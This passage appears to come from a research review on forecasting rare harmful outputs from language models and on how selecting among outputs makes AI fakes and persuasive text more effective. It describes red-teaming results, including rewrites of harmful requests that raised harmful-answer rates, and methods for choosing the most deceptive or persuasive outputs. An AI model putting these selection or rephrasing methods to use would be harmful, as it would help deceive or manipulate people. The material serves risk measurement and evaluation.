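### Measuring a single query with fewer samples

All these forecasts require elicitation probabilities for the test queries, and measuring low probabilities takes many samples. A query that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will show no successes in 500 samples about 95% of the time.

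Importance sampling is a standard way to measure rare events. The tester draws answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. If the original model produces answer x with probability p(x) and the second model with probability q(x), each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) and each harmless one as zero. The estimate is the average over all k answers:

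estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ)·p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The second model produces x with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight, so on average the result equals the original model's rate of harmful answers.

Suppose a model has one possible harmful answer and gives it once in 10,000 tries, while a second model gives it half the time. Of 500 answers from the second model, about 250 will be harmful. Each of these counts as the first model's probability of giving the answer divided by the second's, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The average over all 500 answers is then 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the first model's correct rate, even though that model would probably not have given the harmful answer at all in 500 tries.

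Real models can phrase a harmful answer in many ways, so the weights vary. If the second model rarely produces the answers the original gives when it fails, most estimates will be too low, and a few will be far too high because one answer has a very large weight. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the second model with the original and search for the mixture that should give the most stable estimates. They search using a tenth of the requests, then apply the chosen mixture to all of them.

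For the same five open models, 10 to 20 times fewer samples gave estimates similar to those from 10,000 samples per request. For rates of about 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough.

Their direct measurements limit what this comparison can prove. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful answers. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. Seeing that answer once would take 200 billion samples on average. Such an estimate implies that the model is very unlikely to give the kinds of harmful answer that the second model produced, but nobody has checked whether the estimate is right.

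Logit path extrapolation uses a second model differently. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the two models' logits, the raw scores each model gives to possible next words. A setting α controls the blend, with α = 0 for the less safe model and α = 1 for the original. They measure how often the blended model complies with a request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, then extend the trend to α = 1.

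They found that below a compliance rate of about 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly as α rises. For example, if a blend complies 30% of the time at α = 0.5, 3% at 0.7 and 0.3% at 0.9, the rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.2. Extending that trend to the original model, at α = 1, gives a forecast of about 0.1%. A tester could measure the first two rates with a few hundred samples.

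Pernice and Aranguri tried this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They kept only the requests that the model refused 100 times out of 100, and asked which of these it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method distinguished those requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples.

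The experiment measured ranking with AUROC, the probability that a request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. The AUROC would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. So the experiment shows that the method can find the requests most likely to fail, but the factor of 30 does not apply to estimating how often they fail.

The method also beat a simpler form of importance sampling than the one Angell and colleagues used. Pernice and Aranguri drew their samples directly from the less safe model, without searching for a good mixture. They point out that the straight line is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere. A bend close to α = 1 would be hard to notice, because compliance there is so rare that measuring it takes many samples.

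Both methods require a less safe version of the model and access to its word probabilities. Developers have these for their own models, but outside testers of a closed model usually don't. Both methods also estimate the risk of one query at a time, so they complement the Gumbel-tail method, which extrapolates across queries. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to get the probabilities they need.

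### Where the forecasts can fail

The Gumbel-tail forecasts don't allow for attackers who adapt. In the misuse experiments, one language model wrote all the queries from the same instructions, without seeing how the target responded.

Some evidence suggests that attackers' adaptation doesn't always prevent accurate forecasts for a whole crowd. In the Gray Swan contest, where participants saw the agents' responses, Dziemian and colleagues found that the success rate against each model stayed roughly constant over the two weeks of the main contest. Someone who had measured it in the first few days could have forecast the total number of successful attacks fairly well. But participants could switch between models and scenarios, so individual attackers may have improved and then moved on to harder targets. The same forecast could also be badly wrong for a different group of attackers. Some attack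 strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so a model that resists thousands of attempts may start failing in many scenarios once somebody finds the right strategy.

Small changes in wording can shift the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. The rewrites changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. With Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had a harmful-answer rate of about 1 in 8 million, while the rate for its most successful rewrite was 28%.

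Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to overstate the true rate (the winner's curse), so the researchers checked with fresh samples. For 100 of the requests, they took 100 new answers to the original wording and 100 to the most harmful rewrite. Switching to the rewrite raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A forecast based only on the original wording would badly understate the risk from users who rephrase.

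Forecasting becomes easier if the test includes rewrites. Angell and colleagues put 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests in a test set and successfully predicted the highest risks in the other 70%. However, they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both sets. The experiment shows that a tester can forecast the risks of new wordings of known requests, which is easier than forecasting the risks of requests on new subjects. They also forecast for a set only 2.3 times the size of the test set.

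The setting can change too. In a small pilot, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a computer desktop with ordinary office programs and found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. Sampling more text conversations would not have shown how often these kinds of misuse occur on a desktop.

Forecasts can also be accurate about the wrong quantity. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. The same information in a different word order didn't count, so the measured probabilities were lower than the real risk, perhaps by a lot. The errors in the table show how far forecasts of this proxy were from its measured values. The proxy's tail is fairly predictable, but the tail of real harm could have a different slope.

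A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku measured something closer to real harm. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 full answers per query and counted those that contained a key word. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47, or a factor of three. But the experiment had only 10,000 queries per set-up, and with at most 500 answers per query, the lowest nonzero rate it could measure was 1 in 500. Forecasting is much easier when the behaviour is already that common. The key word could also appear in a refusal or in instructions that don't work.

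A judge model that reads the whole answer measures harm better, but its errors matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 50,000, about 95% of flagged answers are false alarms. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers.

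Finally, real use involves far more queries than anyone has used to check a forecast. Jones and colleagues tested their method on up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained, because measuring the actual outcomes for millions or billions of queries would take too much compute. They expect the method to extend smoothly to those numbers, since a billion queries is only slightly further along a logarithmic axis. That depends on the line staying straight, which corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of exactly zero for the scores. The next table keeps both measured points from the worked example and shows how the forecast for the worst query changes if ξ differs slightly from zero.

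| Queries | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 (straight line) | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.13% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 5.5% |
| 1 million | 1.5% | 6.5% | 27% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 16% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 6% | 45% | 97% |

The choice of ξ changes the forecast by a factor of three at 10,000 queries. At a billion, the most effective query is forecast to work either about one time in 17 or almost every time, depending on ξ. Ten scores are too few to choose between these values of ξ, because the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 for a sample that size.

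A developer can shorten the extrapolation by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and refitting the line as queries come in. After ten million queries, a forecast for the next hundred million extends only tenfold beyond the data. It also reflects the requests users actually make, including any new attacks they have found.

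## Experiments on whether people spot selected fakes

Forecasts of rare outputs don't measure whether those outputs would fool anyone. For a fake photograph or a machine-written text, the relevant per-sample rate is how often people mistake it for the real thing. Researchers usually measure this by mixing real and generated items and asking people to tell them apart, so someone who guesses is right half the time. In most of these experiments, people see only fakes that the researchers chose. Two experiments also showed people unselected outputs from the same generator, so we can measure how much more often people mistake selected fakes for real items.

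### Random and hand-picked poems

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) describes a test of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had it write several continuations of the first two lines of poems by Angelou and other professional poets. One group of readers saw the continuations that the two researchers agreed were best, while the other saw continuations drawn at random from the same outputs. Each of the 185 readers saw ten pairs of poems, with one poem in each pair by a human and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 by telling them apart.

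Readers who saw random poems got 6.55 pairs out of ten right on average. Those who saw hand-picked poems got 5.37, which is not significantly better than guessing. The 95% range for the second figure is about 5.0 to 5.8, so these readers may still have had a slight edge. But selection reduced the average advantage over guessing from 1.55 pairs to 0.37, or by about three quarters.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows how easy this is to miss. It pitted hand-picked poems from a smaller version of GPT-2 against poems by amateurs, and readers were right 50.2% of the time. On its own, that looks like proof that people can't recognise GPT-2's poetry. The random poems in the second experiment came from a larger model, and readers recognised them fairly often. (The human poems were also better in the second experiment, which may have helped.)

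Selection had a smaller effect on which poems readers preferred. Another 384 readers said which poem in each pair they liked more. They chose the human poem 6.69 times out of ten when GPT-2's poem was selected at random, and 6.23 times when it was hand-picked.

### One curated image against a dozen regenerations

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on images. The team made over 3,000 images with three generators (Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion) and kept 450 that did not look artificial at first glance. Visitors to a public website recognised these as AI-generated 76% of the time. To focus on ambiguous cases, the team excluded from this average 68 images that visitors caught more than 90% of the time. Including them would raise the average to about 79%.

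The team then took a random sample of 39 curated images, stratified by how often visitors had spotted them, and ran each image's prompt again at least 11 times. Visitors judged all 482 new images. In one Stable Diffusion example, they had spotted the curated image 37% of the time. They spotted the most convincing of its 12 regenerations 42% of the time, a middling one 59% and the least convincing 83%.

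The curated images were harder to spot than 84% of the regenerations. They were harder to spot than the average regeneration in 35 of the 39 cases, and harder than the best one in 18.

One can convert these results into an equivalent number of draws, although Kamali and colleagues do not. The best of n outputs falls on average at the n/(n + 1) percentile, so 84% corresponds to an n of about five. By this measure, the team's curation was about as effective as a perfect judge picking the best of five images.

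The 18 wins over the best regeneration suggest a higher number. The best of n outputs beats all of m fresh ones with probability n/(n + m). With about 12 regenerations per prompt, a best-of-five image should come first in about 11 of 39 cases. To come first in 18, the images would each have to be the best of about 11. Both results make sense if curation improved some images far more than others. For example, if half of the curated images were as good as the best of 50 and the other half only as good as the best of two or three, both figures would be close to those observed.

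Curation also helped much more with some generators than with others. It made images harder to spot by 19.0 percentage points for Firefly, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 7.8 for Midjourney. One possible reason is that Midjourney's images often had stylistic flaws that were hard to remove, as Kamali and colleagues noticed. If every candidate has the same flaw, such as glossy skin, choosing among them helps little.

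This difference may reverse the ranking of the generators. Visitors spotted Midjourney's curated portraits 76% of the time, Stable Diffusion's 74% and Firefly's 73%. Adding back the gains from selection gives 84%, 91% and 92%, which would make Midjourney's portraits the hardest to spot before selection and the easiest after it. These estimates are rough because the gains come from 39 images, which are split between three generators and include scenes other than portraits.

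### Why the most convincing images seem to gain most

Kamali and colleagues also grouped the gains into bands by how often visitors had spotted the curated image. The last column of the table shows roughly how often visitors spotted the regenerations. Each figure is the gain plus the midpoint of its band, with 85% used for the top band.

| How often visitors spotted the curated image | Gain from curation (percentage points) | Approximate average for its regenerations |
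|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 | 71% |
| 50–60% | 23 | 78% |
| 60–70% | 11 | 76% |
| 70–80% | 8 | 83% |
| Over 80% | 4 | 89% |

Only part of the 31 points in the top row can be credited to the curators. How convincing an image is depends partly on its prompt and partly on luck in that generation. Most images in the top row had good luck, which is how they got such low detection scores. Running the same prompts again doesn't reproduce that luck, so the new images are usually easier to spot.

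This would happen even without curation. If the team had taken one random image from each prompt and grouped the images by score, the hardest to spot as fakes would still have looked better than their regenerations, and the easiest would have looked worse. This effect, called regression to the mean, appears whenever researchers sort cases by the outcome they are measuring.

The bottom row shows that curation had a real effect. Without curation, images that visitors spotted over 80% of the time should have been easier to spot than their regenerations, but they were 4 points harder to spot.

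The size of the effect for a typical image is less certain. The five gains average about 15 points, but if each band supplied a similar number of images, the most convincing images were overrepresented. The average curated image had a detection rate of 76%, and the gain in the band containing that rate was 8 points. For the same reason, the estimate of five draws is probably too high for a typical image.

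The 31 points are still relevant to misuse, though. If people share the images that fool them, they also select on the outcome. An image that spreads because it looks real will then reflect both curation and luck, so the average for its prompt will be a poor guide to how often people spot it as fake.

The experiment has another weakness that the poetry experiment avoided. Visitors scored the curated images in the main phase, and a different group judged the regenerations in the following months. The website also told visitors the right answer after each image, so they could learn as they went. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from differences between the two groups.

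On the other hand, the regenerations were better than what a casual user would get, because the team had already refined the prompts by adding details about the scene and words such as "hyper-realistic". Some of these prompts worked much better than others. A request for a faculty portrait of a blond American woman reliably gave convincing images, while one for a Persian astronaut with a husband and two toddlers reliably gave obvious fakes. A user who switches from the astronaut prompt to the portrait prompt is also selecting, and a comparison within each prompt doesn't count the gain from switching.

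### Curated sets with nothing to compare them to

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell photographs from images made with Midjourney version 7. Participants were right 54% of the time overall and 52% of the time on the AI images. Pavão had run each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, because many of the outputs looked artificial.

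The paper's title claims more than the experiment can support. The experiment shows that people could barely recognise hand-picked Midjourney images of men and women as fake. Two very different generators could have produced this result. One might make images that people spot about half the time, whichever image the user picks. Another might make images that people usually spot, with an occasional one that fools them. A scammer who needs a single portrait could use either, but someone posting thousands of unchecked images would do far better with the first. Only a random sample of Midjourney's images could show which kind of generator it is.

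Pavão admits the selection bias but argues that people who post AI portraits usually choose the most realistic ones too. This is a good defense if the aim is to test whether people can spot the fakes they are likely to see. The result still may not be the worst case, because Pavão chose from only a few images per prompt.

A study from around the same time, Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), got a very different result. Its 1,664 participants were right 85.2% of the time. To make the fakes, Kim and Kim showed 70 real portraits to both ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, had each generator write a prompt to recreate each portrait, and ran the prompt in the generator that wrote it. They describe no step where a person picked the best result.

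The 31-point gap between the two studies can't confidently be attributed to curation, because the generators, the real photographs and the participants also differed. The gap may simply reflect Midjourney making more convincing images of people. Within Kim and Kim's study, the choice of generator alone made a difference of 8 points, with people on phones spotting 80% of ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88% of Imagen 3's.

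Other recent studies choose their fakes in ways that make their detection rates equally hard to compare:

- The researchers behind *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) screened AI videos for realism, then tried 58 real and AI videos on 100 people. They kept 42, partly according to how hard each one was to classify. A pilot like this can remove the most deceptive videos as well as the obvious ones, so it may not make the test harder.
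- For *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), the researchers made one AI clip to match each real one, using a description of the scene and the real clip's first frame. This is closer to a random draw, but the real first frame probably made the clips more convincing than a text prompt would have.
- *MIRROR* (2026) reports a test of 50 people on a pool of over 30,000 images from 27 generators, which is much closer to an average over everything the generators produce.
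- *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) took its AI images from Kamali and colleagues' 450, so the analysts faced fakes that another team had already picked for realism.
- For *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the researchers selected in the opposite direction. They wanted faces that people reliably recognise as artificial, and used a first round of ratings to find them.

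The average detection rate across such studies would depend as much on the researchers' choices as on the generators. Köbis and Mossink warned in 2020 that choosing which outputs to show gives researchers a new way to influence their results, and suggested letting other participants choose. It would also help to know how many outputs the researchers generated for each one they used, and how often people spot fakes randomly sampled from the rest.

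### Whether picking limits fakery at scale

Kamali and colleagues draw a fairly reassuring conclusion from their results. They argue that if the most convincing images depend on someone choosing them, human curation is a bottleneck for anyone who wants to produce fakes in bulk. On this view, the average is the right figure for images released automatically in large numbers, since nobody checks them first.

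I think this is right about floods but has little bearing on smaller operations. Pavão's participants took 7.3 seconds per image on average. At that speed, looking through five images takes about 37 seconds, so one person could pick the best of five nearly 100 times an hour, which is plenty for a romance scammer. That pace would slow down a network that posts tens of thousands of images a day, but such a network can instead post everything and let the audience find the convincing ones.

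Software could also pick the images. Some of the work in Kamali and colleagues' experiment was already automatic, because their Stable Diffusion set-up could find and redraw faces and hands. The regenerations went through the same set-up, and the curated images were still 16.9 points harder to spot. So in 2024, at least, automatic repairs did not replace human selection.

An automatic selector doesn't have to judge images as well as a person does, though, because it can choose from more of them. Always picking the most convincing of five images gains 1.16 standard deviations on average. If the selector's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how well images fool people, it can match that by choosing from about 60. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need about 11,000, which starts to get expensive if someone wants thousands of fakes.

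Existing detectors of AI images may be poor predictors of what people notice. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which cropping and compressing images made some detectors almost useless. People can still see a sixth finger in a compressed image, so these detectors were probably relying on other cues.

Some evidence suggests that users can find convincing text by selecting among a model's outputs. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports how often people mistook each item from 13 language models for human writing. For six of the models, at least 5% of items passed as human at least 75% of the time. At a rate of 5%, a batch of 20 items would contain at least one of these about 64% of the time. But every model also had many items that passed less than half the time, and some of the variation between items may reflect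 who happened to read each one.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested automatic selection. They had nine open models reply to social media posts in the style of particular users. With ordinary prompts, a classifier trained to separate the models' replies from human ones was right at least 85% of the time. The researchers then improved the prompts, generated 20 candidates for each reply and had software keep the one hardest to detect. The AI text could still be detected with 70 to 80% accuracy.

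That is a modest gain for 20 candidates, and better prompts may account for part of it. But a classifier trained on thousands of replies detects fakes much better than someone scrolling past one, so the selected replies might well fool people. The hardest replies to detect were also less similar in meaning to what the real users had written. This matters little for a fake account that only needs to seem human, but more for one that has to get a particular message across.

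## Experiments on selecting the most persuasive text

Text that passes as human writing may not persuade anyone. To measure persuasion, researchers ask people for their opinions after they read a text and compare the answers with those of a control group. The difference, usually in percentage points, is the text's persuasive effect. Researchers need hundreds of readers to distinguish a single message's effect from noise, so most experiments report an average over many messages. A few have also measured how much the persuasive effect increases when someone picks the best messages.

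### Picking the best of three propaganda articles

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment from December 2021. The researchers took six articles from covert propaganda campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. The prompt contained a sentence or two stating the original's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as a guide to style. The researchers discarded drafts that were much too short or too long, but did not otherwise select among them. They then asked 8,221 US adults whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

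| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

Dropping two articles raised the average by 2.1 points, so those two must have scored about 19 points below the other articles on their topics. A typical GPT-3 article gained that much over no article, so these two probably persuaded almost nobody. Anyone who reads the drafts can weed out such failures, since they only have to check whether each article makes its point.

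Choosing the best of three good articles is harder. Doing so added 6.3 points to the result for edited prompts, but Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the same survey answers that they used to score them, so the winner's curse inflates the figure slightly. If about 350 people read each article, sampling noise had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, while a 6.3-point gain from choosing among three articles implies a total standard deviation of about 7.4. Luck then accounts for roughly 0.8 of the 6.3 points.

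A propagandist would need a survey of the same size to choose this well. Someone choosing by their own judgment, with a selector accuracy of 0.3, would gain a little under 2 points.

### A model that chooses every reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of selection. Across three studies, 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

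For some of these chats, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies in the second study and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the one predicted to move their opinion most.

This worked well for two open Llama models that the researchers had given only basic chat training. It worked much less well for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which their developers had already trained extensively. The last column of the table shows each gain divided by E(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20.

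| Persuading models | Candidates per turn | Gain from selection (points) | Gain divided by E(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, second study | 12 | 2.32 | 1.42 |
| Commercial models, second study | 12 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Commercial models, third study | 20 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The precision-weighted average gain for commercial models was 0.63 points. Selection raised the effect of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

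Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models may write more consistent replies, which gives the selector less variation to choose from. The last column, which divides the gain by E(n), fits this explanation. Under the formula for an imperfect selector's gain, the result equals ρσ, the selector's accuracy times the spread of the candidates. That product was more than three times as large for the open models as for the commercial models in the third study.

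The selector could also have been less accurate for commercial models. Unfamiliar style is an unlikely reason, because the selector was trained on conversations with GPT-4o. But accuracy here is a correlation, so it falls when the candidates are more alike, even if the selector's errors stay the same size. When those errors are large compared with the real differences between candidates, ρσ shrinks with the square of the spread (σ). In that case, the commercial models' replies may have varied only about 1.8 times less than the open models' replies, rather than 3.3 times less.

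These figures are only a summary, because the formula describes a single choice and the selector made about seven in each chat. Each choice also changed what the participant said next, and so which replies were possible later. If seven turns contributed equally and independently to the final opinion, the gains would add up sevenfold, but the spread between whole conversations would be only √7 times the spread for one turn. The value of 1.42 would then overestimate ρσ for whole conversations by a factor of about 2.6. Real turns are not independent, since a strong early reply may reduce the effect of later ones. The last column is therefore useful for comparing the models, but it doesn't measure how much their conversations vary.

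The selector also chose only among replies to the same prompt. The researchers therefore call their result a likely lower bound, because replies to different prompts would vary more. Their other results show how much a user can gain from choices that come before any reply:

| Choice | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
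| The best of 12 replies at each turn, open models | 2.3 |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence instead of a basic one | 2.3 |
| The best of 12 or 20 replies at each turn, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

For someone using a commercial model, picking a good prompt was therefore worth more than three times as much as picking among replies.

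Another approach is to train a model on the most persuasive texts instead of selecting them each time. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations and found no significant gain (0.26 points). But in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a model trained on conspiracy material changed attitudes by 0.103 on that study's scale, and further training on persuasive text raised this to 0.178. Where such training works, it raises the model's average persuasiveness. An ordinary evaluation would therefore detect the change, but only if it tested the new model.

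### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the choices of model, prompt, training and personalisation that moved opinions most. In the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had disagreed with the statement beforehand, it was 26.5 points, compared with 15.2.

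Selecting the 500 conversations in which people had moved furthest would have overstated the effect, because some would have ranked that high partly by luck (the winner's curse). The researchers limited this bias by cross-fitting. They predicted each conversation's effect using only other conversations, so its own luck did not help it reach the top 500.

Cross-fitting doesn't remove sampling error. If opinions after the chat vary by 20 points around what the earlier ratings predict, the margin of error with 500 conversations is nearly 2 points either way. The comparison with 9.4 also overstates the combination's benefit, because that average includes weak models and poor prompts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points without the selector, so a user who had already chosen that model would gain only about 4 points more.

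The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. They contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. An accuracy test on typical conversations would miss most of this increase.

Methods that made the text more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The automatic selector lowered the share of the open models' claims that were accurate by 2.2 percentage points. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence reduced accuracy much more. With that prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

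The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, though. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The number of claims, true or false, mattered more, but it explains little of the selector's effect. The selector added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models. At the 0.3 points per claim that the researchers estimated by comparing prompts, those account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain.

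A selector that learns from simulated people may favour falsehoods more strongly than one that learns from real people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes tests in which one language model tried to persuade another. Out of 42 strategies, misrepresentation and false information were among those most strongly associated with a change in the listener's beliefs. Simulated listeners are much cheaper than a survey, which gives people a reason to use them when selecting persuasive text.

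### How much single messages differ

Campaign advertisements provide good evidence on how much messages differ in their real effects, because campaigns test many of them in the same way. In the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of the real effects was about half the average effect. (*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the spread for 2018 from 1.5 points to 1.4, which changes none of the conclusions.)

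These differences are hard to predict. The researchers had assistants code each advertisement for features such as its tone, its messenger and the emotions it appealed to. Of 39 comparisons, only one gave a significant result in the same direction across elections. It linked how pushy an advertisement was to how much people liked the candidate, but not to how they planned to vote. Yet the differences do seem to last. When Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed other experiments that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better the second time.

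Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found little sign that the effects of political advertisements vary. They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, and it differed little between parties, between attacks and positive messages, or between battleground states and other states.

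Their estimate of the spread was 2 points, which would be large compared with an average of 0.7, but the variation was not statistically distinguishable from sampling noise (p = 0.07). Each weekly experiment had only 1,000 or 2,000 participants, divided among three or four conditions, so real differences of about a point would have been very hard to detect. The archive is better evidence for presidential advertisements because it has 292 of them from 2020. Their estimated spread is between 0.14 and 0.50 points.

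*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) is the closest equivalent for AI text. The researchers had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The messages had an average effect of 5.77 points. After adjusting for model size, the standard deviation of the effect was 3.42 points between messages, 2.32 between issues and 0.98 between models. Which message someone reads therefore matters more than which of two similarly sized models wrote it.

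The next table gives the expected gain from choosing among 100 messages, assuming that their effects are normally distributed.

| Messages | Average effect | Spread | Gain, perfect selector | Gain, accuracy 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Advertisements, 2020, below presidential level | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Advertisements, 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
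| AI messages, 2024 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 8.6 | 2.6 |

The last row is probably too high for a current model. Many of the 24 models were small, and some of their messages were incoherent or argued for the wrong side. Models that often made these mistakes were not persuasive. If a fifth of the messages had no effect and the rest were equally good, the spread would be 2.9 points, which leaves only about 1.8 points for differences among messages that were coherent and argued for the right side. The best models of 2024 already wrote on topic every time, and this ability largely explained why bigger models were more persuasive.

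GPT-3's two useless articles fit the same pattern. An early model's average was low partly because of its failures, so a user could gain a lot just by discarding them. Once a model stops failing, its average rises and users gain less from selection.

### Newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven commercial models on 19,145 Americans. On immigration, a chat with one of the four models in the first study raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. (The chatbots wrote about 600 words per conversation, so people also got more material than a video of 30 to 60 seconds can hold.)

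The second study compared four models from late 2025, each with two prompts. The plain prompt only asked for persuasion, and the other was the fact-based prompt that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

| Model | Plain prompt | Fact-based prompt | Both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
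| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four models with the plain prompt and the smallest with the fact-based one, so an evaluation that used only the fact-based prompt would have ranked it last. Its average effect across the two prompts was 15.6 points, but a user who tried both and kept the better one would get about 20.

Some of these gaps are noise, since most of the estimates have standard errors of 3 to 5 points. But GPT-4.1 also did worse with the fact-based prompt in the first study (12.7 points versus 17.1), so GPT-5's result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Claude models also came first overall in both studies. The best prompt for one model can be a poor choice for another, so someone who copies a winning prompt from an older experiment may get less persuasive text.

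Selecting persuasive people offers a comparison with selecting persuasive text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 1,154 members of the British public competed in a four-round tournament to change strangers' minds. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to a new experiment with fresh conversations, so luck in the tournament could not inflate the result. The selected people moved opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people recruited at random.

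Selection explains only part of that 2.5-point difference. The winners also had higher pay, large prizes, several days' notice and about three hours of practice. Hackenburg and colleagues found a pooled standard deviation of only about 0.7 points within groups of human persuaders. If the entrants varied by that much, even a perfect choice of the top tenth would have gained only about 1.2 points.

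The AI models in the same experiments, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 13.9 points per conversation. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people was 9.9, for an elite debater who had trained against the AI. Selecting the best of the weaker group can't close the gap when the two groups are this far apart and vary this little.

All these experiments scored text by how much it changed opinions, which may not be what a user wants. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) also measured whether people signed a real petition. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, effects on opinions and on signing had a correlation of only 0.05. In a second study, which compared eight strategies, the fact-based one was best at changing opinions and worst at getting signatures.

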